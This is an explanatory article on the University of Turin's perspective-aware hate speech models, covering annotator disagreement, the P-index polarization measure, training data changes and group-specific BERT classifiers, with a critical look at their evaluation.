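# Perspective-aware hate speech models by Sohail Akhtar, Valerio Basile and Viviana Patti

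## How hate speech data are labelled, and what the Turin group set out to change

Perspective-aware hate speech models learn to flag hateful text from the separate judgements of different groups of people. Most hate speech detectors learn from one merged judgement instead. Before the model is trained, several people read the same tweet, and if they disagree about whether it is hateful, a vote decides the label. Sohail Akhtar, Valerio Basile and Viviana Patti, computer scientists at the University of Turin, suspected that this vote discards useful information, especially when the outvoted people belong to the group that the tweet attacks. They worked on perspective-aware models between 2019 and 2021.

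Hate speech usually means language that disparages people because of their ethnicity, gender, religion, sexual orientation or a similar characteristic. But it has no agreed definition, as Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021) acknowledge in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, and platforms such as Twitter write their own. The people who label the data therefore have much room for judgement.

### From tweets to a classifier

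A hate speech classifier labels a text as hateful or not hateful. Developers give a learning algorithm thousands of labelled examples, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible.

Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, lists what labelling requires: a set of texts, guidelines that describe the phenomenon, a scheme of permitted labels, and a group of annotators, who read and label each text. Annotators are either experts or crowd workers, whom researchers hire through an online platform. Scholars, activists and victims of hate speech are all called experts, and so, Basile remarks, are the researchers' own students and friends, who often do the work. Crowd workers are easier to find in large numbers, but researchers have less control over who they are.

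Several annotators label each text, and the researchers then merge their labels into a gold standard, the single set of labels treated as correct. The most common method is majority voting, which gives each text the label that most of its annotators chose. Ties need an extra rule, and some teams discuss disputed cases. Researchers train the model on most of the labelled texts, often 80%, and test it on the rest by measuring how well its predictions match the gold standard. The same vote therefore determines both what the model learns and which answers count as correct in the test.

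Before merging the labels, researchers usually check how well the annotators agree. Raw percentages are misleading when most texts are harmless, because two people who nearly always say "not hateful" will nearly always agree. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators read 100 tweets. They both call 10 of them hateful and 80 not hateful. On the other 10 they differ, and each is alone in saying "hateful" five times. Their raw agreement is 0.90. But each said "hateful" 15 times, and two people who labelled at random at that rate would still agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of the tweets. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

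κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

Three other numbers describe the classifier. Suppose the gold standard for the same 100 tweets contains 15 hateful ones, and the classifier flags 12 tweets, 9 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, 9/12 = 0.75. Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flagged, 9/15 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67. It stays close to the lower figure, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 on rare hate speech by flagging everything. Accuracy is much less useful here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right on 85 of the 100 tweets while catching no hate speech.

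In all three measures, "hateful" means hateful according to the gold standard.

### What a majority vote removes

If two Muslim annotators label a tweet about Muslims hateful and three non-Muslim annotators label it not hateful, the gold standard lists it as not hateful, just as it would if all five had found it harmless. If the tweet goes into the training set, the model learns from it as an example of acceptable speech. If it goes into the test set, a model that labels it hateful, as the two Muslim annotators did, gets a false positive, which lowers its precision.

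Majority voting is a good remedy for carelessness, since different annotators make mistakes on different tweets and the rest outvote them. But when the same two of the five annotators are repeatedly outvoted on the same kind of tweet, the gold standard becomes biased in one direction across the whole dataset. Recruiting more annotators who resemble the other three will not correct that bias.

Some evidence of this predates the Turin studies. In 2016 Zeerak Waseem found that feminist and anti-racist activists disagreed systematically with crowd workers in how they labelled data. Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, cite that result when they warn that majority voting may sideline minority perspectives. The activists differed from the crowd workers in commitment and knowledge, but not necessarily in ethnicity or religion. The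 comparison therefore supports the view that it matters who labels the data, but leaves open which traits matter. Bias can also lead annotators to flag too much as hate speech. Akhtar and colleagues point to 2019 work by Maarten Sap and others, who found that hate speech labels correlated with markers of African American English, and that models trained on such labels were likely to reproduce the pattern.

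### Misreadings and differences of opinion

The Turin group hypothesises that people's backgrounds (ethnicity, culture, social circumstances) shape how they judge a message, so annotators with similar backgrounds will tend to label alike. They draw on research on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, and extend it to opinions about hate speech. If they are right, some of what researchers treat as noise in the labels is information about the annotators.

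Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them has misunderstood the text, perhaps by missing the irony in a tweet or having a weak grasp of the language. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish such failures of comprehension, which can lower any agreement score, from polarization, in which annotators agree within groups but disagree between them. Basile similarly separates genuine mistakes from "heartfelt disagreement", and makes the strong claim that when people differ in this way over what is offensive, all of them are correct.

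Kappa does not distinguish between the two. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) mention a kappa of just 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, a level of disagreement few people would attribute to cultural differences between pathologists.

Basile used a simulation to try to separate difficulty from subjectivity. Ten artificial annotators, in two equal groups, labelled 1,000 items. Raising the "difficulty" setting made annotators more likely to give a wrong label. Raising "subjectivity" made the right label for an item more likely to depend on the annotator's group. When Basile trained and tested a classifier on majority labels, its accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but this relationship weakened as the task became more subjective. The relationship was much clearer when Basile trained and tested a separate classifier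 on each annotator's own labels and averaged the ten accuracies. Merging labels can therefore make it hard to tell whether a task is difficult or subjective. Basile built the two groups into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real annotators fall into such groups.

With real annotators, researchers have to look for patterns that distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. Mistakes should be spread across people and tweets, while opinions should differ by group. This is not conclusive, because members of a group can share a misreading. For example, three people who learned English late might all miss the same joke. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem in the field, and they are not sure when it is possible at all.

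### The papers and the wider programme

Akhtar's doctoral thesis, *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities*, brings most of this work together. It dates from the academic year 2020–2021, and Basile and Patti supervised it. Among the papers behind it, *A New Measure of Polarization in the Annotation of Hate Speech* introduced the P-index, a score for how far the annotators of a single text split into opposed groups. Akhtar, Basile and Patti presented that paper in November 2019 at the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence's conference in Rende. In 2020 they used the index to divide annotators into two groups and trained a classifier on each group's labels. They described this in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, a four-page paper for the HCOMP conference on human computation and crowdsourcing.

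Both papers relied on labels that other people had collected. For *Whose Opinions Matter?*, a preprint posted on 30 June 2021, Akhtar and colleagues recruited their own annotators, including immigrants of Muslim background, to label tweets about Brexit. That November, Fell, Akhtar and Basile published *Mining Annotator Perspectives from Hate Speech Corpora*, which Patti did not co-author. The earlier method tried every possible division of the annotators into two groups, which limited its practical use. The clustering work in the thesis addresses this by automatically grouping people by how similar their annotations are, so it can handle many annotators and more than two groups.

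Basile has argued that researchers across the field should publish every dataset with its pre-aggregated annotations, meaning each annotator's labels before any vote, and should test models for subjective tasks against those labels too. Otherwise a model that captures several viewpoints is still scored against a single answer. Basile and colleagues call the general approach data perspectivism. In its weak form, researchers collect many labels for each text but may still merge them, while in its strong form they keep all the labels through training or evaluation. They concede that the approach takes more annotators, fits badly with standard learning methods and makes evaluation harder because there is no longer a single right answer. Akhtar and colleagues cite in support the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an online appeal to researchers not to publish datasets with merged labels alone, to promote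 perspectivist methods, and to send in links to relevant papers and datasets. The manifesto is not independent support, because Basile and his co-authors describe it as a statement of their own ideas in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024).

The Turin group also had a practical reason to want individual labels: none of their methods can run without them.

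### The three shared datasets

The 2019 and 2020 papers use the same three datasets of tweets, and each tweet has a yes-or-no label. The kappas below are Fleiss' kappas over all annotators.

| Dataset | Language | Tweets | Positive (hateful) | Share positive | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | English | 6,361 | 810 | 12.7% | 0.58 |
| Racism | English | 6,361 | 100 | 1.6% | 0.23 |
| Homophobia | Italian | 1,859 | 224 | 12.0% | 0.35 |

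The Sexism and Racism datasets both come from a single collection, Waseem's 2016 study, which covered 6,909 tweets labelled as sexism, racism, both or neither. Waseem released only the labels and the tweets' identification numbers, and some tweets had disappeared from Twitter by the time the Turin group downloaded the texts, which left 6,361. Akhtar and colleagues made two yes-or-no datasets from these. In Sexism, tweets labelled "sexism" or "both" are positive and the rest are negative, so a tweet that is racist but not sexist is a negative example. In Racism, tweets labelled "racism" or "both" are positive and the rest are negative. Because the two datasets share the same tweets and annotators, a result that holds on both is weaker confirmation than one that holds on two separate collections.

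At least four annotators, including both activists and crowd workers, labelled each of these tweets. The activists could skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowd workers saw only tweets that the activists had labelled. According to Akhtar and colleagues, a majority vote had already merged the activists' labels into one, so some of the disagreement was lost before the Turin group started. When the remaining labels tied, the group sided with the activists.

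The low kappa for Racism can mislead, because racist tweets are so rare in this collection that annotators would agree on nearly all tweets by chance. If each annotator had flagged racism as often as it appears in the gold standard, a kappa of 0.23 would correspond to raw agreement of nearly 98%. The annotators agreed that most tweets were not racist but had trouble agreeing on which few were.

Researchers on the European project ACCEPT collected the Homophobia tweets using keywords related to LGBT+ topics. Arcigay, Italy's main LGBT+ rights organisation, recruited five volunteers to label them, choosing people who differed in age, education and personal views on LGBT+ issues. Some of the volunteers were members of the LGBT+ community. They could answer "homophobic", "not homophobic", "doubtful" or "neutral". Akhtar and colleagues counted the last three as negative, so the final labels don't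 distinguish doubt from a judgement that a tweet was not homophobic.

The researchers did not know the personal backgrounds of the individual annotators in any of the three datasets. They had to infer the groups from the labels alone and, as Akhtar and colleagues later wrote, could only assume that the groups reflected those backgrounds.

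## Measuring polarization among annotators

The Turin researchers had to group annotators using only their labels, so they needed a measure that distinguishes disagreement between groups from scattered disagreement, which kappa does not do. The P-index scores each tweet separately and is high when annotators agree within each of the two groups but the groups disagree with each other.

### How to calculate the P-index

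The calculation needs a split of the annotators into two groups and an agreement score, *a*. For each tweet, one calculates *a* within each group and across all the annotators.

The agreement score, a, comes from the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far observed counts are from expected counts. The expected counts are equal numbers of each label, which represents total disagreement. Suppose five of six annotators label a tweet hateful and one does not. An even split would be three and three, so the statistic is (5 − 3)²/3 + (1 − 3)²/3 ≈ 2.67. Dividing by the six annotations gives a ≈ 0.44. With only two labels, a is simply the squared difference between the two label shares, here (5/6 − 1/6)² ≈ 0.44. The score ranges from 0 for an evenly divided group to 1 for a unanimous one.

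The P-index is the average agreement within the groups, multiplied by the disagreement among all the annotators:

P = ½ × [a(group 1) + a(group 2)] × [1 − a(all)]

Both Akhtar's thesis and the 2021 paper by Akhtar and colleagues print *a* as *one minus* the chi-squared ratio. This must be a misprint. With the "one minus", a unanimous group would score 0 and an evenly divided group 1, the reverse of the surrounding description, and the formula would not reproduce the worked examples. The following cases omit the "one minus" and label hateful as 1 and not hateful as 0.

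| Group 1 | Group 2 | a(group 1) | a(group 2) | a(all) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

When three annotators call a tweet harmless and the other three call it hateful, each group is unanimous and the overall vote is a tie, so P reaches its maximum of 1. If one member of the first group calls the tweet hateful instead, that group's agreement falls to (2/3 − 1/3)² ≈ 0.11. The overall vote is now four to two, so overall agreement is also 0.11, and P = ½ × (0.11 + 1) × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.49. Five annotators can never tie, so P is only 0.96 when groups of two and three are each unanimous and oppose each other.

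If a second member switches, five of the six annotators call the tweet hateful and the majorities of both groups agree, yet P is still 0.31. A middling score therefore doesn't mean that the groups hold opposite views. The index is also the same whichever group finds the tweet hateful. Akhtar gives two tweets from the Sexism dataset with a P-index of 1, where only the first group objected to one and only the second group objected to the other.

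### A pilot with known groups

The group first tried the index on annotators whose backgrounds it knew. Six people labelled 119 tweets about Brexit that contained keywords related to immigrants or Muslims. Three were volunteers of Muslim immigrant background (the Target group), and three were Western researchers with annotation experience (the Control group). If background shapes judgement, dividing the six by background should give more polarization than dividing them another way.

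The mean P-index was 0.18 for the real groups, compared with an average of 0.09 for the nine other ways of dividing the six annotators into two groups of three. Akhtar concludes that the index had detected a divergence of opinion between communities and ethnic backgrounds.

About a dozen tweets on which the Target group unanimously chose one label and the Control group the other would account for the whole gap between the real split's score of 0.18 and the other nine splits' average of 0.09. Each such tweet scores 1 under the real split and 0.11 under each of the others. The test is also statistically weak. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if background made no difference, the real split would have a one in ten chance of scoring highest. And because 0.09 is an average, one of the other nine splits could in principle have scored higher than 0.18.

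The agreement between pairs of annotators is more persuasive. Every pair in the same group agreed better (with kappas from 0.46 to 0.60) than any pair from different groups (0.16 to 0.36). These six people probably did fall into two camps over hate speech. But the Control group's members also had professional experience of annotation, which could have made them label alike for reasons unrelated to ethnicity or religion.

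The figure of 0.18 means little without the 0.09 beside it. Imagine six annotators who ignore the tweets and flip fair coins. Their labels can come out in 64 equally likely ways:

| How the six labels fall | Ways | P |
|---|---|---|
| All six alike | 2 | 0 |
| One against five | 12 | 0.31 |
| Two against four, the two in the same group | 12 | 0.49 |
| Two against four, the two in different groups | 18 | 0.10 |
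| Three against three, along group lines | 2 | 1 |
| Three against three, across group lines | 18 | 0.11 |

The average score over all 64 possible outcomes is 0.24. The coin-flippers have no opinions, but they score higher than the real annotators, who agreed on many tweets and so produced many zeros. A mean P-index is useful only when compared with the means that the same labels would give under other groupings.

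### Searching for hidden groups

Akhtar and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper that they had to search for the groups in the three shared datasets. For each possible split of the annotators into two groups, they calculated the P-index of every tweet and averaged the results over the dataset. They kept the split with the highest average. This is quick with four or five annotators, but the number of splits roughly doubles with each extra annotator. Twenty people can be split in 524,287 ways, so the researchers later turned to clustering.

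The search always selects a way to group the annotators, even if they have nothing to be divided about. One check is to compare agreement within the selected groups with agreement among all annotators. The researchers' own definition of polarization requires agreement to be clearly higher within the groups.

| Dataset | Kappa, all annotators | Kappa, group 1 | Kappa, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit pilot (known groups) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
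| Homophobia | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Sexism | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Racism | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Average agreement within the two groups is much higher than agreement among all the annotators in the Brexit pilot, but only slightly higher in Homophobia and hardly higher in Sexism and Racism. The best available split of the Racism annotators therefore left them agreeing with their own group about as much as with everyone, which is poor evidence that the search found two perspectives on racism.

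The evidence is thin because, when four annotators are split into two pairs, a tweet can score only three values. It scores 1 if the vote is two against two along group lines, 0.375 if one annotator dissents, and 0 if the vote is unanimous or both pairs are divided. A lone dissenter gives 0.375 however the annotators are paired, so the choice between splits depends entirely on the tied tweets. By chance, about a third of those would line up with each of the three possible pairings. To rule out chance, the researchers could have repeatedly shuffled the labels among the annotators within each tweet, rerun the search, and recorded the best mean P-index each time.

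A group of one causes a different problem, because a single person always agrees with themselves. The formula gives each group equal weight, so when one annotator is isolated, one of the two agreement scores it averages is always perfect. Four annotators who label by flipping a coin have an average polarization of 0.31 when split into pairs, but 0.46 when split into one and three. An unrestricted search would therefore tend to single out individuals. For Homophobia, the researchers considered only splits into two and three. Akhtar writes that they tried all possible splits of the four Sexism annotators, but both groups in the winning split have a kappa, which requires at least two people, so that split must have been into pairs.

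The four sets of labels in the Sexism and Racism data may not come from four individuals. One set is the merged vote of the activists. The total number of annotators is undisclosed, so different crowd workers may have supplied the other sets on different tweets. If so, the search grouped sets of labels that do not each represent one person.

### What the most polarized tweets look like

Researchers can also sort a dataset by P-index and read the most polarized tweets first, which is useful before training a model and depends less on the groups being real. In the Homophobia data, the word "gender", which Italians borrow from English to refer to modern gender theories, was about seven times as frequent among the most polarized tweets as among those with a score of 0. The word "homophobic" and its variants were almost three times as frequent among the tweets with a score of 0 as among the most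 polarized. The annotators agreed about tweets that discussed homophobia but were divided over gender theory, schools and family values.

Some high scores may reflect misreading rather than polarization. One tweet in the Racism data with a P-index of 1 is about a hunting trip on a farm, and its hashtag is a racist slur that is also American slang for a raccoon. Two annotators labelled it racist, most likely because they missed the raccoon meaning, and two did not. The Turin group wanted to keep comprehension and polarization separate, but the index cannot distinguish a shared misreading like this from a difference of values.

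Akhtar suggests that one group labelled harmless tweets racist because its members were activists and therefore more sensitive. But the activists' merged vote can account for at most one of that group's two sets of labels.

### Deleting and duplicating tweets

In 2019 the group also used the index to alter training data. Akhtar and colleagues later explained their reasoning, which was that a classifier learns better from tweets on which opinions are less polarized. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates hateful from harmless examples. Its only input was the words in each tweet, weighted by how distinctive they were.

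They tried two changes. The first deleted the tweets with the highest possible score, 1 for Sexism and Racism and 0.96 for Homophobia. The second duplicated the less polarized tweets. In Sexism and Racism, every tweet scoring below 0.375 appeared twice. Homophobia had more steps, with up to five copies of the least polarized tweets. Allowing for rounding, the corrected formula produces the cut-offs of 0.32, 0.3552 and 0.5328 for five annotators. They did not change the test sets, and they averaged the results over five random divisions of the data. The F1 scores for hateful tweets, in per cent, were as follows.

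| Dataset | Unmodified | Deletion only | Duplication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 78.7 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Racism | 18.4 | 19.9 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| Homophobia | 19.0 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 33.7 |

F1 rose on all three datasets, mostly because the classifier found more of the hateful tweets. With both changes, recall went from 71.6% to 74.0% on Sexism, from 11.0% to 19.8% on Racism and from 11.4% to 26.2% on Homophobia. Precision improved on Racism, from 55.4% to 69.8%, but fell on Homophobia, from 61.0% to 47.9%. Akhtar takes the higher recall as a sign that highly polarizing tweets confuse the classifier.

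The percentages are based on small counts. Each Racism test set contained about 20 racist tweets, so the classifier went from finding two of them to finding four.

Duplication could also have helped for a reason unrelated to polarization. A support vector machine balances fitting its training examples against keeping the boundary simple. Doubling every example gives more weight to the fit, which can help a classifier pick up a rare class. The researchers came close to doing this with the Racism data, because they duplicated every unanimous tweet. If the annotators had a raw agreement of nearly 98%, as their kappa implies, at least 95% of the tweets were unanimous. Deletion alone, which more directly tests whether polarized tweets do harm, raised F1 on Racism by only 1.5 points. The experiments lack a comparison run that duplicates tweets regardless of their P-index.

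The scheme also did not consistently favour tweets on which people agreed. In Sexism and Racism, a tweet that divided both pairs of annotators had a P-index of 0, so it appeared twice even though the vote was a tie. In Homophobia, a tweet with a three-to-two vote and one dissenter in each group appeared four times, while a tweet with a single dissenter appeared two or three times. The tweets that the researchers deleted from Sexism and Racism were all ties too, and their gold labels came from a rule that let the activists decide. Removing them may have helped simply because those labels were uncertain.

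A second experiment in the thesis gives further reason to doubt that the P-index caused the improvement on Racism. The researchers ranked annotators by their average agreement with the others, removed the one who agreed least, and recomputed the gold standard. F1 fell from 76.7 to 76.2 on Sexism and from 40.1 to 29.6 on Racism, and rose from 33.0 to 35.2 on Homophobia. The starting scores matter more than these changes, because without any modification the same kind of classifier scored 40.1 on Racism here but 18.4 in the first experiment, and 33.0 against 19.0 on Homophobia. The settings or the random divisions must have differed. On Racism, this unexplained gap is almost twice the gain from deleting and duplicating tweets, and the unmodified score of 40.1 is well above the best modified result of 29.7.

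Both experiments treat dissent as a fault in the data. One removes tweets on which two groups hold firm and opposite views, and the other removes the annotator who disagrees most often, who might be the only member of the targeted community. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of preserving minority perspectives, and in 2020 the researchers began to model the two groups separately instead.

### Polarization without a split, and against chance

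Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, have since measured polarization without dividing the annotators first. Their measure, the normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU), is based on the shape of the ratings and needs a graded scale, for example from 1 (civil) to 5 (very toxic). If a bar chart of one post's ratings has a single peak, the bars never get taller moving outwards from the tallest one. A rise means there is a second peak. nDFU is the largest rise from one bar to the next, divided by the height of the tallest bar. If five annotators choose 1, one chooses 3 and four choose 5, the largest rise is from zero to four and the tallest bar is five, so nDFU is 4/5 = 0.8.

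On 15 example distributions, nDFU had a correlation of 0.90 with the average judgement of 60 researchers who study polarization. The P-index has had no comparable test against expert opinion. But nDFU is useless for the Turin datasets as they stand, because they have only two labels. In a histogram with two bars, the other bar can't be taller than the tallest, so nDFU is always 0, even when the annotators are evenly split.

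Pavlopoulos and Likas also found a way to handle polarized posts in training without deleting them. They put them into a third class, next to "civil" and "toxic", which kept them separate from the examples of those two classes. When classifying new posts, they ignored the third class and took the likelier of the original two. The average F1 score for the two classes rose from 0.58 to 0.64 on their smallest dataset, and by 0.01 on the two others. This supports the 2019 intuition that polarized examples are poor training material for a single yes-or-no classifier, though the benefit was slight on the larger datasets.

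To find the cause of polarization, they check whether each group's ratings, taken separately, have a single peak. If so, group membership explains the polarization of that post. One post described homosexuality and transgender identity as deviations from normal behaviour. LGBTQ annotators considered it toxic, while a control group did not. However, small groups pass this check too easily, because the ratings of one person always have a single peak. Small groups inflate the P-index for the same reason.

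In 2026 researchers introduced apunim, a metric that accounts for chance. It compares the nDFU within a group with the nDFU of random partitions of the same annotators, and tests whether the difference is significant. Some polarization was inherent in the comments, meaning that no known or hidden grouping explained it, but a search for the best split would still have assigned it to two groups. Across four datasets of toxic or hateful language, the annotators' gender and ethnicity did explain part of the polarization, which supports the Turin group's underlying hypothesis. The researchers also warn against pooling ratings across comments, because groups may take opposite sides on different comments and cancel each other out. The P-index avoids this problem because it scores each tweet before averaging. Its main limitation is that the Turin group had only four to six annotators, while estimates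 of group polarization kept getting steadier up to about 20 annotators per comment.

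## Training a separate model for each group of annotators

The Turin researchers next trained a separate classifier on each group's labels, instead of deleting the tweets that divided the annotators. In their 2020 paper, Akhtar and colleagues asked whether splitting annotators by polarization reveals different perspectives on hate speech, and whether models trained on those perspectives detect hate speech well. They reported that these models outperform one trained on all the annotators' merged labels.

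### Four classifiers from one dataset

Akhtar, Basile and Patti divided the annotators into two groups, using the split with the highest mean P-index. They took a majority vote inside each group, so every tweet had a Group 1 label and a Group 2 label as well as the gold label. They then fine-tuned one copy of BERT on each of the three sets of labels. BERT is a language model that Google trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, and fine-tuning adapts it to a single task with labelled examples. For the Italian tweets they used AlBERTo, a similar model trained on Italian Twitter data.

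The model trained on the gold labels is the baseline, and the other two are the group models. The fourth classifier, called Inclusive, needs no training. It labels a tweet hateful if at least one group model does. The researchers reasoned that hate speech is rare and that people from different backgrounds notice different instances of it. Akhtar writes in his thesis that this represents all perspectives equally, and that one can trace each decision to the group behind it.

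The Inclusive rule doesn't treat the groups' judgements quite equally, because a tweet is flagged if either group flags it, even when the other disagrees. If one group recognises a word as friendly slang and the other takes it for a slur, the tweet is always flagged. The rule therefore wouldn't correct for annotators who flag too much, such as those who mistake African American English for abuse.

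All four classifiers faced the same test set, a fifth of each dataset. The researchers repeated each experiment five times, because fine-tuning starts from partly random settings, and averaged the scores. These are the results for hateful tweets:

| Dataset | Measure | Baseline | Group 1 | Group 2 | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Precision | 0.812 | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.665 |
| | Recall | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.907 | 0.939 |
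| | F1 | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.778 |
| Racism | Precision | 0.852 | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.532 |
| | Recall | 0.194 | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.612 |
| | F1 | 0.312 | 0.488 | 0.419 | 0.542 |
| Homophobia | Precision | 0.415 | 0.302 | 0.531 | 0.302 |
| | Recall | 0.231 | 0.471 | 0.178 | 0.502 |
| | F1 | 0.273 | 0.355 | 0.262 | 0.367 |

Inclusive had a higher F1 than the baseline on all three datasets, but Group 1 fell slightly below the baseline on Sexism, and Group 2 fell slightly below it on Homophobia. Inclusive also did worse than Group 2 alone on Sexism. On Homophobia, Group 1 had higher recall but lower precision than the baseline, while Group 2 had higher precision but lower recall. Neither model therefore improved on all three measures, although the paper says the group models had higher precision, recall and F1 on this dataset.

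If the test set contained a fifth of the 810 sexist tweets, or 162, the baseline would find about 115 of them and raise 27 false alarms, while Inclusive would find about 152 and raise 77. That is 37 more sexist tweets for 50 more false alarms. A moderator who reads every flagged tweet might accept the extra work, but automatic deletion would remove 50 more harmless tweets. Compared with Group 2 alone, Inclusive would find only about five more sexist tweets and raise 20 more false alarms.

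Of about 20 racist test tweets, the baseline would find about four and Inclusive about 12. F1 on Racism also varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 for both classifiers. That figure understates the uncertainty, because every run used the same test tweets.

The test sets may have contained more hateful tweets than this. Akhtar's thesis also gives precision and recall for the non-hateful tweets, and all the figures are consistent only if the test sets contained about 180 sexist and 33 racist tweets. A random fifth of the data would rarely contain that many, so the researchers may have used a different rule for tied votes here. On those numbers, Inclusive correctly flags about 40 more sexist tweets than the baseline and wrongly flags nearly 60 more non-sexist ones, so the trade-off is much the same.

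Some of the improvement in 2020 may also reflect a weak baseline. In the group's earlier experiment on unreliable annotators, the unmodified word-based classifier had a higher F1 on all three datasets than the 2020 BERT baseline, although the comparison is rough because the test tweets were different.

### Did the models learn perspectives?

Inclusive labels a message as hateful if either group model does, so its recall can't be lower than that of the better group model, whatever the two models have learned. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this rule biases Inclusive towards the positive class. They could have measured the effect by applying the same rule to two baseline models from different runs. But the rule can't fully explain Inclusive's higher recall on the Racism dataset, where each group model alone had more than twice the baseline's recall.

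The group models may simply have flagged tweets more readily. These classifiers score each tweet and flag it if the score passes a cut-off. When hateful examples are rare, the usual cut-off tends to miss many of them. Lowering it would raise the baseline's recall and somewhat lower its precision, but the researchers didn't try this.

The disagreements between the two group models suggest that they differed largely in how readily they flagged tweets. Akhtar reports that in one run they disagreed on 82 tweets in Sexism, 15 in Racism and 38 in Homophobia. One model flagged about 67 of the 82 disputed tweets in Sexism, and one flagged about 30 of the 38 in Homophobia. So one model mostly flagged what the other did plus some more, whereas models of groups with different sensitivities should each flag some tweets that the other accepts. Akhtar read the disputed tweets and concluded that the models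 had picked up the annotators' backgrounds, but he didn't know those backgrounds. He also found many of these tweets hard to interpret without knowing the people and events they mentioned.

How the researchers broke ties could matter even more. The Sexism and Racism groups were pairs, and two annotators who disagree have no majority. Neither the paper nor the thesis explains how such tweets got their group label. In these data, about 15% of individual labels are "sexist" and 3.6% are "racist". If the annotators within each pair used the positive label at about those rates, their kappas imply the following shares of hateful examples:

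| Dataset | Gold standard | Group labels, ties count as hateful | Group labels, ties count as not hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 12.7% | about 20% | about 10% |
| Racism | 1.6% | about 6% | about 1% |

If ties counted as hateful, each group's Racism model was trained on about four times as many positive examples as the baseline. That could easily double its recall even without any difference in perspective.

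In Waseem's data, these groups may not be groups of people, because the four columns of labels may not each come from one person. Any division into pairs puts the activists' merged column with one crowd column and leaves the other two crowd columns together. There may therefore be no reason to expect the labels in a group to reflect a shared culture or upbringing. The Homophobia data don't have this problem, since the same five volunteers labelled the tweets.

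Training models on random splits of the annotators would have tested several of these explanations together. If random splits produced the same gains, the gains would not come from polarization. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of control for toxic content in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They added layers to a model for annotators' sociodemographic groups and compared it with a version that assigned annotators to groups at random. The real groups brought no significant improvement. These groups were based on known attributes, not a search for polarization, so the result doesn't refute the Turin experiment, but it shows why the control is needed.

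### The objection to majority-labelled tests

The researchers argue that their own test was unfair to the group models. Akhtar says that one shouldn't evaluate perspective-aware models on traditionally merged labels. If the Group 2 model flags a tweet that the Group 2 annotators also flagged but the overall majority found harmless, the test counts this as an error, even though the model did what it was designed to do.

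The objection is sound, but it also undermines the positive results. A higher F1 on majority labels means a group model predicts the majority's opinion better than the baseline does. That is useful, but it is odd evidence for a separate perspective, because a model trained on a group that differed from the majority should do worse on this test.

Since the researchers had each annotator's labels for the test tweets, they could have scored both group models against both groups' labels. If each model had predicted its own group's labels best, that would have been much better evidence that the models had learned two perspectives. They did not report this comparison for these datasets.

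### Clustering annotators by labels and words

Besides being feasible only for a handful of annotators, the P-index search needed everyone to label every tweet and gave no account of what the groups disagreed about. Fell and colleagues addressed these problems in 2021 by comparing annotators in two ways. Akhtar's thesis describes the steps:

1. Measure how well each pair of annotators agrees on the labels, using Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows for missing labels. Then cluster the annotators by these scores.
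2. For each annotator, calculate how strongly each word is associated with the label "hateful". If someone nearly always flags tweets containing a certain slur, that slur gets a high score. Then cluster the annotators again, this time by how similar their word scores are.
3. Keep only the annotators who fall into the same cluster both times, and examine the words and tweets that distinguish the clusters.

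The second step is meant to show why annotators agree. Two people might flag many of the same tweets, but one could be reacting to insults against Muslims and the other to swearing.

Fell and colleagues applied the method to the three earlier datasets, the Brexit tweets and two further collections. One of these has 3,199 Italian tweets about migrants and minorities, and the other has 27,341 English tweets, which annotators could label as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. The percentages below are the shares of labels that were "hateful".

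| Dataset | Cluster A | Cluster B | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit | 3 people, 20.5% | 2 people, 5.8% | A is sensitive to Islamophobia |
| Sexism | 3 crowd columns, 16.4% | Activists' column, 11.1% | B pays more attention to context |
| Racism | 3 crowd columns, 4.2% | Activists' column, 1.7% | B is sensitive to insults against Asians and Jews |
| Homophobia | 2 people, 9.3% | 2 people, 22.1% | B is sensitive to attacks on the church |
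| Italian, migrants | 7 people, 30.9% | 7 people, 22.3% | B is sensitive to xenophobia |
| English, general | 45 people, 4.1% | 41 people, 15.4% | B is sensitive to homophobic slurs |

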